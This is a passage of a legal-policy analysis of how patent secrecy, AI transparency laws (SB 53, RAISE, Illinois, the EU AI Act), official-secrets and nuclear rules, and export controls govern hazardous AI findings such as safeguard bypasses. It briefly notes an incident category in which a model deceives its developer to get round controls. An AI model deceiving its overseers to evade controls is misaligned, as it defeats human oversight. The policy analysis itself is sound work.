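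On the national security ground, the IPO tells patent attorneys that it looks for defence technology, not anything merely suitable for military use. The UK Patent Office's *Technology Which May Be Subject to Section 22*, a partly redacted list from 2008, covers ciphers, biological agents and software specially adapted for military or intelligence purposes, but excludes computers "of commercial type". The unredacted entries do not mention AI, although ministers can add categories. Mathys and Squire's *Filings of secret ‘National Security’ patents increase 36% in a year* (2024) reports 61 secret filings in 2022, up from 45 in 2021. The IPO receives roughly 19,000 patent applications a year.

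#### Filing abroad

An inventor could avoid these controls by applying first in another country, so both governments restrict foreign filing. For an invention made in the United States, the applicant needs a licence to file abroad until six months after filing a US application. The US application also counts as a request for the licence.

Section 23 of the British Act applies only to military technology and information that might endanger national security or public safety. Before filing abroad, a UK resident with such an invention must either get permission or file in Britain and wait six weeks without hearing from the IPO. Breaking the rule knowingly or recklessly is a crime, again punishable by up to two years in prison. UK IPO's *Section 23* notes that the rule depends on residence and overrides an employment contract. A researcher living in London who works for an American lab may therefore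 need British permission even if the contract says the lab always files in the United States first. If colleagues in San Francisco helped invent the method, the lab may need clearance from both countries.

These rules cover only applications for patents and similar rights. A researcher who emails the same method to a colleague abroad breaks neither rule, though export controls may apply.

### Orders on AI inventions

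No AI patent application is publicly known to be under a secrecy order in either country. That is weak evidence that none exists, because an inventor under an order usually cannot describe the invention. Aftergood's figures list the agencies that requested the orders but not the inventions. The Navy requested 168 of the 356 new American orders in 2024 and the Air Force requested 113, and some of those could well involve AI for weapons or surveillance.

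British patent lawyers expect the question to come up. Kangxin's *The Secret Life of Patents* lists AI and drones among current security worries, and 3PB's *Faizul Azman writes an article on how the UK National Security Law* (2025) includes patent secrecy among the rules that can apply to AI models with military uses. An order on a defence contractor's targeting software is easy to imagine, but one on a frontier developer's general training method is much less likely. The developer would first have to apply for a patent, and it has little reason to describe its best method to a government office when it can keep it secret.

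## Transparency laws and what they let developers withhold

A lab can keep a training method out of the patent system by not applying for a patent, but the transparency laws that the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted since 2024 require developers to publish safety information or send it to officials. Some of that information could be dangerous, so each law lets developers withhold some information from the public. But none of these laws forbids employees or outsiders to reveal what a developer has withheld.

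### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

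When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Giving a model to an evaluator for testing does not count as a release, so it does not require a report.

Because the act requires only summaries, a lab can usually comply without describing a hazardous finding in detail. It can leave out the training method entirely. The capability result belongs in the report, because a test of whether a model can help with a weapon is an assessment of catastrophic risk, but the lab can summarise the result without giving the procedure that produced it.

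### The grounds for redaction

If a document that a developer publishes under SB 53 would otherwise include something sensitive, the developer may make redactions that are "necessary" to comply with federal or state law, or to protect:

- the developer's trade secrets
- the developer's cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

A developer needs only one of these grounds to withhold information. A safeguard bypass may have no commercial value and therefore not qualify as a trade secret, but the developer can still withhold it to protect public safety. The cybersecurity ground covers only the developer's own security, so a developer that wanted to withhold a flaw in another company's software would have to rely on public safety. An evaluator's secret test procedure is not the developer's trade secret, but the developer could redact it if publication would be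 dangerous.

In the published version, the developer must say what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. A lab might write that it removed a method for eliciting dangerous biological advice to protect public safety. If that sentence would itself help an attacker, the lab could be vaguer, as METR had to be about some of the material that Anthropic cut from its report.

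The requirement that redactions be "necessary" should make it hard to justify removing a capability result along with the procedure, since people can usually learn that a model is dangerous without learning how to exploit it. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that redacted an alarming score but kept the reassuring commentary might break that rule even if it had an arguable reason for the redaction.

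### Reports that only officials read

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

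A hazardous finding is not in itself a critical safety incident. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and death or injury resulting from the theft of a model or the loss of control over it. The only incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lab that finds a bypass therefore has no incident to report until somebody does serious harm with it.

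The state asks for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. A developer can supply all of this without explaining a dangerous technique, which matters because the permission to redact applies to documents the developer publishes and does not mention reports to the state.

California's public records law lets people request documents that state agencies hold. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports, because the legislature found that releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use assessments. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade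 secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

The exemption covers incident reports that developers submit to the Office of Emergency Services, so a police force that received a 24-hour warning would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for investigation records, to withhold it. California law also does not govern a copy held by a federal agency, which would need a basis in federal law to refuse a request. A developer would do well to leave the working details of a bypass out of a report unless the recipient needs them to protect people.

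### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the final version, which is closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's grounds for redaction almost word for word, along with the duties to explain each redaction and keep the unredacted original for five years.

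The reporting rules are stricter. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Developers must also send summaries of internal-use risks to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that this office has broad power to make rules, which its Californian counterpart lacks. The office could therefore ask for further reports, and perhaps set out how developers must justify redactions.

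RAISE also exempts reports from public records requests, but the exemption for internal-use assessments appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to reports under section 1421, but the duty to send the assessments is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption as legislators evidently intended. The state's general exemptions for trade secrets and for information that could endanger life would also help protect the assessments. A separate exemption clearly covers reports that the office sends to other government bodies.

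### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to require independent audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor take effect a year later.

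The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows redaction on the same grounds, but each year a large developer must also let an independent auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so it could report that a redaction was unnecessary.

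To protect its secrets or public safety, the developer may limit note-taking and copying, require confidentiality, and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The auditor could therefore examine a dangerous test procedure without taking a copy away.

State officials have a weaker right of access than the auditor. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, with appropriate redactions, and send the same redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. Yet the public records exemption covers any unredacted copy that officials hold, so the legislature seems to have expected them to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

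### The EU's AI Office

The EU's 2024 AI Act entitles different audiences to different information about general-purpose models. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe three tiers: regulators can ask for technical documentation, companies that build on a model receive the information they need to do so, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules against new models from 2026 and existing ones from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

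A voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and a company that stays outside the code must show compliance by other means. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a signatory must give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release, though it can get a short extension if it sends an interim report. The report must be "without redactions" unless national security law requires them. Trade secrecy is therefore no reason to withhold part of it from the regulator. The AI Office learns far more about hazardous findings than a reader of a Californian transparency report does:

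| Finding | What California requires in the public report | What a signatory tells the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Nothing specific | A high-level description, including, for example, a new design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read |
| Safeguard bypass | Nothing specific | The limits of the safeguards, and the technique itself if it helped to cause a serious incident |
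| Capability result | A summary of the assessment and its results | All relevant results, how testers drew out the ability, and at least five random samples from each test |
| Software flaw | Nothing specific | Usually nothing, unless it plays a part in a serious incident |

Incident reports under the code may be the most sensitive documents, because the developer has to analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any way someone got round the safeguards. That analysis could amount to a working bypass. The first report is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days after a death and 15 days after other serious harm. The analysis of the cause can come later.

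The code requires less openness towards the public. A signatory has to publish a summary of its model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can remove material that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the code does not require it to explain the removals.

#### What Article 78 binds officials to do

The AI Office could end up holding dangerous details from several competing labs, so it matters that it keeps them secret. Article 78 of the act requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential. *Recital 167*, part of the act's preamble, applies this to "all parties involved in the application of this Regulation" and lists public and national security interests separately from trade secrets. An official who receives a bypass must therefore protect it even if it has no commercial value.

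Margoni and King stress that Article 78 limits what authorities may pass on but does not excuse a developer from giving them information. They also note that the protection for trade secrets does not apply where the trade secrets directive allows disclosure, such as to reveal misconduct. The clause on public and national security has no such exception, so a dangerous procedure would stay protected even if the trade secret claim failed.

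Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, is less confident that regulators will get what they need. Gauci argues that a company can delay enforcement just by claiming that information is secret, because Article 78 has no procedure for resolving the dispute. One proposed remedy would give companies 30 days to justify a claim, after which the regulator would see the material in a secure setting.

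Both works rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company could not decide for itself which information was too secret to disclose, and that an authority or court had to weigh the interests. The case concerned an individual's rights under data protection law, so it does not settle a dispute between a lab and the AI Office, but its reasoning would help the Office. Gauci's criticism applies less strongly to labs that have signed the code, since they have already agreed to hand over their reports uncut.

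### Who can challenge a redaction

In California, nobody is specifically responsible for checking whether a redaction was necessary. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. Developers must keep the original text for five years, and without that rule the attorney general might have nothing to compare with the published version. New York and Illinois raise the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations, but they also leave enforcement to the state and rule out private lawsuits.

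A journalist or researcher who suspects that a lab has hidden an embarrassing result can complain to the attorney general but cannot ask a court to order its release. Whistleblower rules protect staff who work on safety incidents if they report a violation of SB 53. METR could judge five of Anthropic's redactions in 2026 because the company let it see the redacted text, but the act does not require developers to give outside reviewers this access.

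The New York and Illinois rules have not taken effect, so no one has been able to challenge a redaction under them. In a California case, the attorney general would have to show that a redaction was unnecessary without revealing the passage to the public. A judge could read it in private, as judges do in trade secret cases. The penalty would be small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but a finding that it had hidden a danger by claiming to protect public safety could hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

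### Permission to stay silent

These redaction rules limit what a developer has to publish, but they do not give the developer a claim against anyone who reveals the redacted text. An employee who posts it online or a journalist who prints it does not break SB 53. The developer would have to sue for breach of contract, breach of confidence or misuse of a trade secret, each of which has its own difficulties.

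The state laws allow developers to withhold information but do not require them to. A lab that published a working bypass in its transparency report would not break SB 53, however reckless that was. Similarly, the Illinois act allows a developer to impose confidentiality terms on its auditor but does not impose them itself. A lab that forgot to set those terms would have to argue that the auditor owed it a duty of confidentiality in equity.

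The transparency laws could still help a lab in an English confidence case. Suppose the lab publishes a report with a notice that it has removed a test procedure to protect public safety, and a newspaper later receives the full version. The newspaper would find it hard to deny knowing that the procedure was confidential, so it would probably owe the lab a duty of confidence under Lord Goff's rule. Careful redaction is also evidence that the lab took reasonable steps to protect a trade secret. A lab that leaves the procedure in the published report loses both arguments.

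### Federal proposals to override the state laws

President Trump's executive order on a national AI policy tells federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. The administration's policy framework also calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so an override would need an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

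All three states also let officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting system in place of part of their own rules, if the federal system is about as strict or stricter. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal system only if it included comparable audits.

Anthropic circulated a much broader proposal in Congress in 2026, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host and critic of the draft, says it would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans and tests, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. That would undo most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The federal government could halt a dangerous model only by persuading a court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days.

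Anthropic defended the draft but promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law, calling it "not precise enough", according to The Next Web. As Wiblin understood it, the company would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency shutdown mechanisms, but had not offered to let states halt a model themselves.

A federal override of state transparency laws on the terms of the leaked draft would not weaken a lab's power to keep a bypass secret. The lab would not need permission to redact what states could not make it publish, and its contracts and trade secret claims would be unaffected. But it would no longer have to explain its redactions to the public or keep the unredacted original for five years, unless Congress imposed similar duties.

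## Secrecy imposed by the state

A state can go further than the transparency laws and forbid disclosure, whether or not the developer agrees. Britain and the United States have done this mainly for military and nuclear information, and they also control which foreigners may receive other sensitive technology. Legislators wrote these rules to address spying, bombs and arms exports, so whether they bind an AI lab's staff depends on a link to the government, nuclear weapons or a foreign recipient.

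### Official secrets and classified information

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 binds people mainly because of their jobs. Members of the security and intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose anything about that work without authority, even if it does no harm. For other Crown servants, such as civil servants and soldiers, and for government contractors, the act covers only certain kinds of information, and prosecutors often have to show that the disclosure was damaging. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

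Staff of the UK AI Security Institute are Crown servants. If one of them posted a safeguard bypass learned about at work, the most relevant provision would be section 4 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers information whose disclosure leads to a crime or would be likely to. Section 4 does not depend on whether the bypass has commercial value or whose model it defeats, so it fits a dangerous technique better than trade secret law does. There is no known prosecution over AI research. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the case of a former MI5 officer, the House of Lords held that a defendant charged under section 4 cannot argue that the disclosure was in the public interest.

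A researcher at Google DeepMind who discovers the same bypass is not a Crown servant and usually not a government contractor, so the act doesn't apply. The act could apply if the researcher learned of the bypass while working on a ministry's contract, or if an official passed it on in confidence. It can also bind a journalist who receives an official's leak and has reason to know that it is a leak.

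In the United States, a 2009 executive order similarly limits classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Lab staff come under these rules when they do secret work for the government. In 2024, for example, Anthropic let nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy test a Claude model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Research that a lab pays for and carries out on its own computers normally stays unclassified, however dangerous it is. The Espionage Act of 1917 applies to anyone who holds "information relating to the national defense", but courts have limited it to information that the government has kept closely guarded.

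### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. The restriction applies from the moment the information exists, even if whoever produced it has no link to the government. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources. The government classified his work. According to Secrecy News, it has also at least twice classified privately developed methods of enriching uranium with lasers.

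It is a crime to communicate restricted data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe the data will do either. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is "about to" violate the act.

A capability result could fall under this law if it concerns nuclear weapons. A score showing that a model can help with weapon design is not design data, but the model's answers may be. If an answer combined public facts into a workable design, the transcript could be restricted data as soon as the model produced it. Zhang and Henderson think the weights of a downloadable model (the numbers that make it up) could also be restricted data if users could extract such a design from them. If the model runs on the developer's servers, filters might block such answers, and only those that got through would be a problem.

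The judge in the *Progressive* case paid little attention to the publisher's state of mind once he had found the information dangerous. Zhang and Henderson suggest, by analogy, that developers who have publicly warned about their models' weapons risks would struggle to deny having reason to believe the models could do harm. If courts accepted that argument, a lab that published a frank risk assessment would be more exposed than one that kept quiet.

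The act would not normally cover the training method, the safeguard bypass or the software flaw. It also has no equivalent for biology, so a procedure for getting help with a pathogen is not secret from the moment it is created. Britain's Atomic Energy Act 1946, which is narrower than the American law, makes it a crime to pass on details of atomic plant and processes without a minister's consent, unless the information has already lawfully reached the public.

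### The hydrogen-bomb article

The US government tested the born-secret rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer and anti-nuclear activist without a security clearance, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out the design of a hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The department sued to stop publication. It accepted that much of the material was public but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

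Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He did not think the article would let somebody build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, and relied on the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress had authorised injunctions. He saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy, and thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation".

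The information was already becoming public. In May a researcher for the defence found reports on thermonuclear weapons on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed a long letter about the bomb's design by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had followed the case. The government dropped the case the next day, before the appeal court could rule, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

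The injunction delayed one article for about six months. That would usually be long enough to repair a software flaw, but a training method or a way to bypass a downloaded model's safeguards would need to stay secret for much longer. The Los Alamos reports also weakened the government's case, because it was asking a court to suppress information it had failed to protect. A lab that asked the state for help after leaving its own files unprotected would face the same difficulty.

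### Export controls on knowledge

The US Export Administration Regulations cover information as well as goods. They define controlled "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a covered item. Sharing this technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A lab could therefore need a licence to discuss controlled technology with its own foreign researchers.

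The regulations exempt published information and the results of fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and share without commercial or security restrictions. University work on AI usually qualifies, but a lab's secret training method does not, because the company is withholding it for commercial reasons. Even so, the lab needs a licence only if the rules cover the method, and few AI methods are on the control list.

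If the rules did cover a hazardous training method, a lab could need a licence to email it to one colleague in another country but could normally post it online without one, because published work is exempt. In Britain, the Export Control Act 2002 also bars ministers from restricting ordinary scientific communication, or the release of information to the public, unless the restriction is necessary.

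Existing export controls come closest to covering the software flaw. They cover technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defences, but exempt reporting vulnerabilities to the people responsible for fixing them. An American lab can therefore tell a foreign software maker about a flaw in its product, but may need a licence to sell working attack code to someone else abroad.

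#### Ron Fouchier's licence

The Dutch government applied export controls to a scientific paper in 2012. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended that journals leave out key details, then changed its mind after seeing a revised version. The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, because EU rules controlled technology connected with the virus. The rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

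Fouchier at first said he would submit the paper without a licence. He then applied under protest, received the licence in April 2012 and published in June. Erasmus later challenged the requirement. In 2013 a Dutch court upheld it, reasoning that the work had a practical aim and went beyond basic research, and that the paper contained new methods even though it built on published ones. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such a paper needs a licence.

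Under the lower court's reasoning, the exemption for public information does not cover findings that are still unpublished. A government could then review a hazardous paper before publication whenever the author sent it to a journal outside the EU. US rules avoid this by exempting manuscripts submitted for publication. The Dutch licence requirement also depended on the virus being on a control list. A European AI researcher with a new safeguard bypass would need a licence only if the bypass counted as technology for a listed item.

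### The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to a commercial AI model because of a safeguard bypass. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly alerted the Treasury Secretary, and officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to do.

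On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving two of its AI models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

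#### The legal basis

The letter relied on two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown found the letter new in three ways. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Finally, it used a power tied to particular countries to impose a worldwide restriction.

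Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Model weights fit the rules best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. Under a broader theory that covers dangerous outputs, a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it helps someone develop or use software for cyberattacks. The same reasoning could cover a dangerous finding written down by a person, if it was unpublished and being sent to a foreigner.

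The letter covered Anthropic's models but did not mention Amazon's separate report on the bypass, so it did nothing to keep the bypass secret. If the bypass had spread, the controls would have limited the harm because nobody could use Fable 5.

#### Objections and withdrawal

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair process set out in statute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, sided with the government. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks described the bypass as enabling a cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

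Anthropic's later tests supported its account. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could reproduce it. Anthropic was testing its own claims, but it also reported that the government's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

Others objected to the procedure or the consequences:

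- Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick for the legal basis and a timetable.
- More than 80 security executives and experts urged the administration to lift the controls, and the European Commission warned that they should not discriminate, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).
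- Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

On 26 June the department allowed about 100 American companies, agencies and laboratories to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, but Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government early access to major new models and notice of significant bypasses. Officials will therefore learn about some hazardous findings at Anthropic through a commitment that no statute requires.

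Legion dropped its lawsuit in July (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no court ruled on the controls. At a House hearing that month, the official in charge of export controls said that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

The department has since gone further in regulating remote access, but for hardware, with a November rule on the use of advanced chips through data centres abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this departs from the department's earlier guidance on cloud computing. The same rule formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put model weights on the control list.

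### Proposals to classify AI research

Some researchers want the state to control dangerous AI methods the way it controls nuclear data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which an international body would classify certain AI research as controlled or prohibited. It cites the born-secret rule as a precedent. The body's role would be like that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which decided what nuclear research information was safe to publish.

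Unlike any private claim, such a scheme would prevent a lab from publishing a restricted training method even if it wanted to, and would also bind someone who discovered the method independently. But the scheme would have to comply with the US Constitution, since most frontier developers are in the United States.

#### What the government would have to prove

Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that enforcing such a scheme would be a classic prior restraint, a direct ban on publishing private speech. Classifying a document does not by itself create a prior restraint. The Pentagon Papers were classified, but the restraint began only when the government asked a court to stop newspapers from publishing them. To win such an order, the government would have to prove the direct, immediate and irreparable damage that Justice Stewart required in that case.

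Mark and Scher doubt that a theoretical risk would be enough. In 1979 the government could point to what hydrogen bombs do, but when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. AI agents have since broken into real companies, but the victims contained the attacks, which fell far short of irreparable damage to a nation.

The four example findings would fare differently under the test. The government's case is probably weakest for the training method, because another developer would have to build a model with it and that model would then have to cause harm. A flaw in software that runs hospitals could cause direct and immediate damage, but a judge might think the maker could fix it in time. A bypass that gave full access to a model's help with a weapon would come closer to meeting the test, provided the government could prove both that the model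 gives real help and that the bypass works. For a capability result, the government would have a much stronger case against publishing the procedure than against publishing the score.

Free speech protection also depends on what the government restricts. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but probably not model weights, which nobody reads as an expression of ideas. They rely partly on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court treated his source code as speech, although its decision does not bind courts today. On this view, the government could restrict the release of a finished model more easily than a paper explaining how to train it.

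Mark and Scher think that courts would apply a lower standard to a licensing system for releasing models than to a ban on publishing research, if the system had clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a court. In *Holder v Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They think that judges could treat AI help with biological weapons similarly.

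#### Authority from Congress

No agency currently has the power to classify private AI research. The Supreme Court requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher think a decision to classify this research would qualify. They reject the Defense Production Act as a substitute because its purpose is to secure supplies for defence, not to keep knowledge from spreading.

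Ordinary rulemaking would also be slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposal, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final version may need another 90-day review. A rule defining a dangerous training method could be out of date before it took effect. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI classification from some of these steps. This would also give outside researchers fewer chances to point out that a definition was too broad.

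The government could avoid part of the constitutional problem by getting people to agree to secrecy. In *Snepp v United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, and he lost the profits from a book he had published without submitting it. A lab that wanted government contracts or classified threat information could accept similar terms for its staff. Such agreements would not cover independent researchers or labs that refused the terms.

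### The case against secrecy and the replies

#### Open science

Classification would make it harder for outsiders to check a lab's claims or to work on its safety problems. If the government had classified the model designs that OpenAI's dismissed researchers campaigned against, publicly discussing how those designs work could have been a crime, and labs in different countries would have struggled to agree to avoid methods they could not describe to each other.

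Secrecy can also entrench the companies that already know the secret. In July 2026 more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the Trump administration to preserve access to models that anyone can download. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the companies argued that restrictions would concentrate power in a few developers. Several of them sell or release such technology, so they also had commercial reasons to oppose restrictions. Their argument is at least as strong for classified methods, which only approved labs could use.

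Supporters of classification can reply that early nuclear secrecy did some good before any law required it. Mark and Scher recount that American scientists withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Historians disagree about how much that error mattered. A comparable AI finding would be harder to contain, because a reader could try it without rare materials. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and prefer to regulate its use at home.

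Mark and Scher concede that enforcement would be extremely difficult. Prosecutors often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence may reveal more secrets. Even the military could not prevent Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, from sharing top secret documents in Discord chat rooms before his arrest in 2023. Classification would still deter large companies, which have offices to search and executives to prosecute, and are the most likely to use a training method at full scale.

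#### Secrecy that hides the risk

The born-secret rule covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture. In an article that Mark and Scher cite, Morland objected that the one policy ever to have risked the nation's survival was therefore exempt from the First Amendment and closed to open debate. A rule that covered all research on dangerous AI abilities could likewise prevent the public from learning that those abilities exist.

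The June controls are a recent example of the problem. The government did not publish the letter or its evidence when it acted, so people at first had to rely on Anthropic's account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested that the department issue public guidance on the threat and what would resolve it. Officials could have done that without describing the Amazon technique.

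Judge Warren's distinction between policy and technical detail partly answers this concern. The state could classify the procedure that draws out a dangerous ability and require the lab to announce that the ability exists. The 2009 executive order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, or to classify basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. But officials make the first decision, and a member of the public who cannot see a document has little evidence to challenge that decision. An AI classification law would need an independent body with full access to the secret material and the power to order its release.
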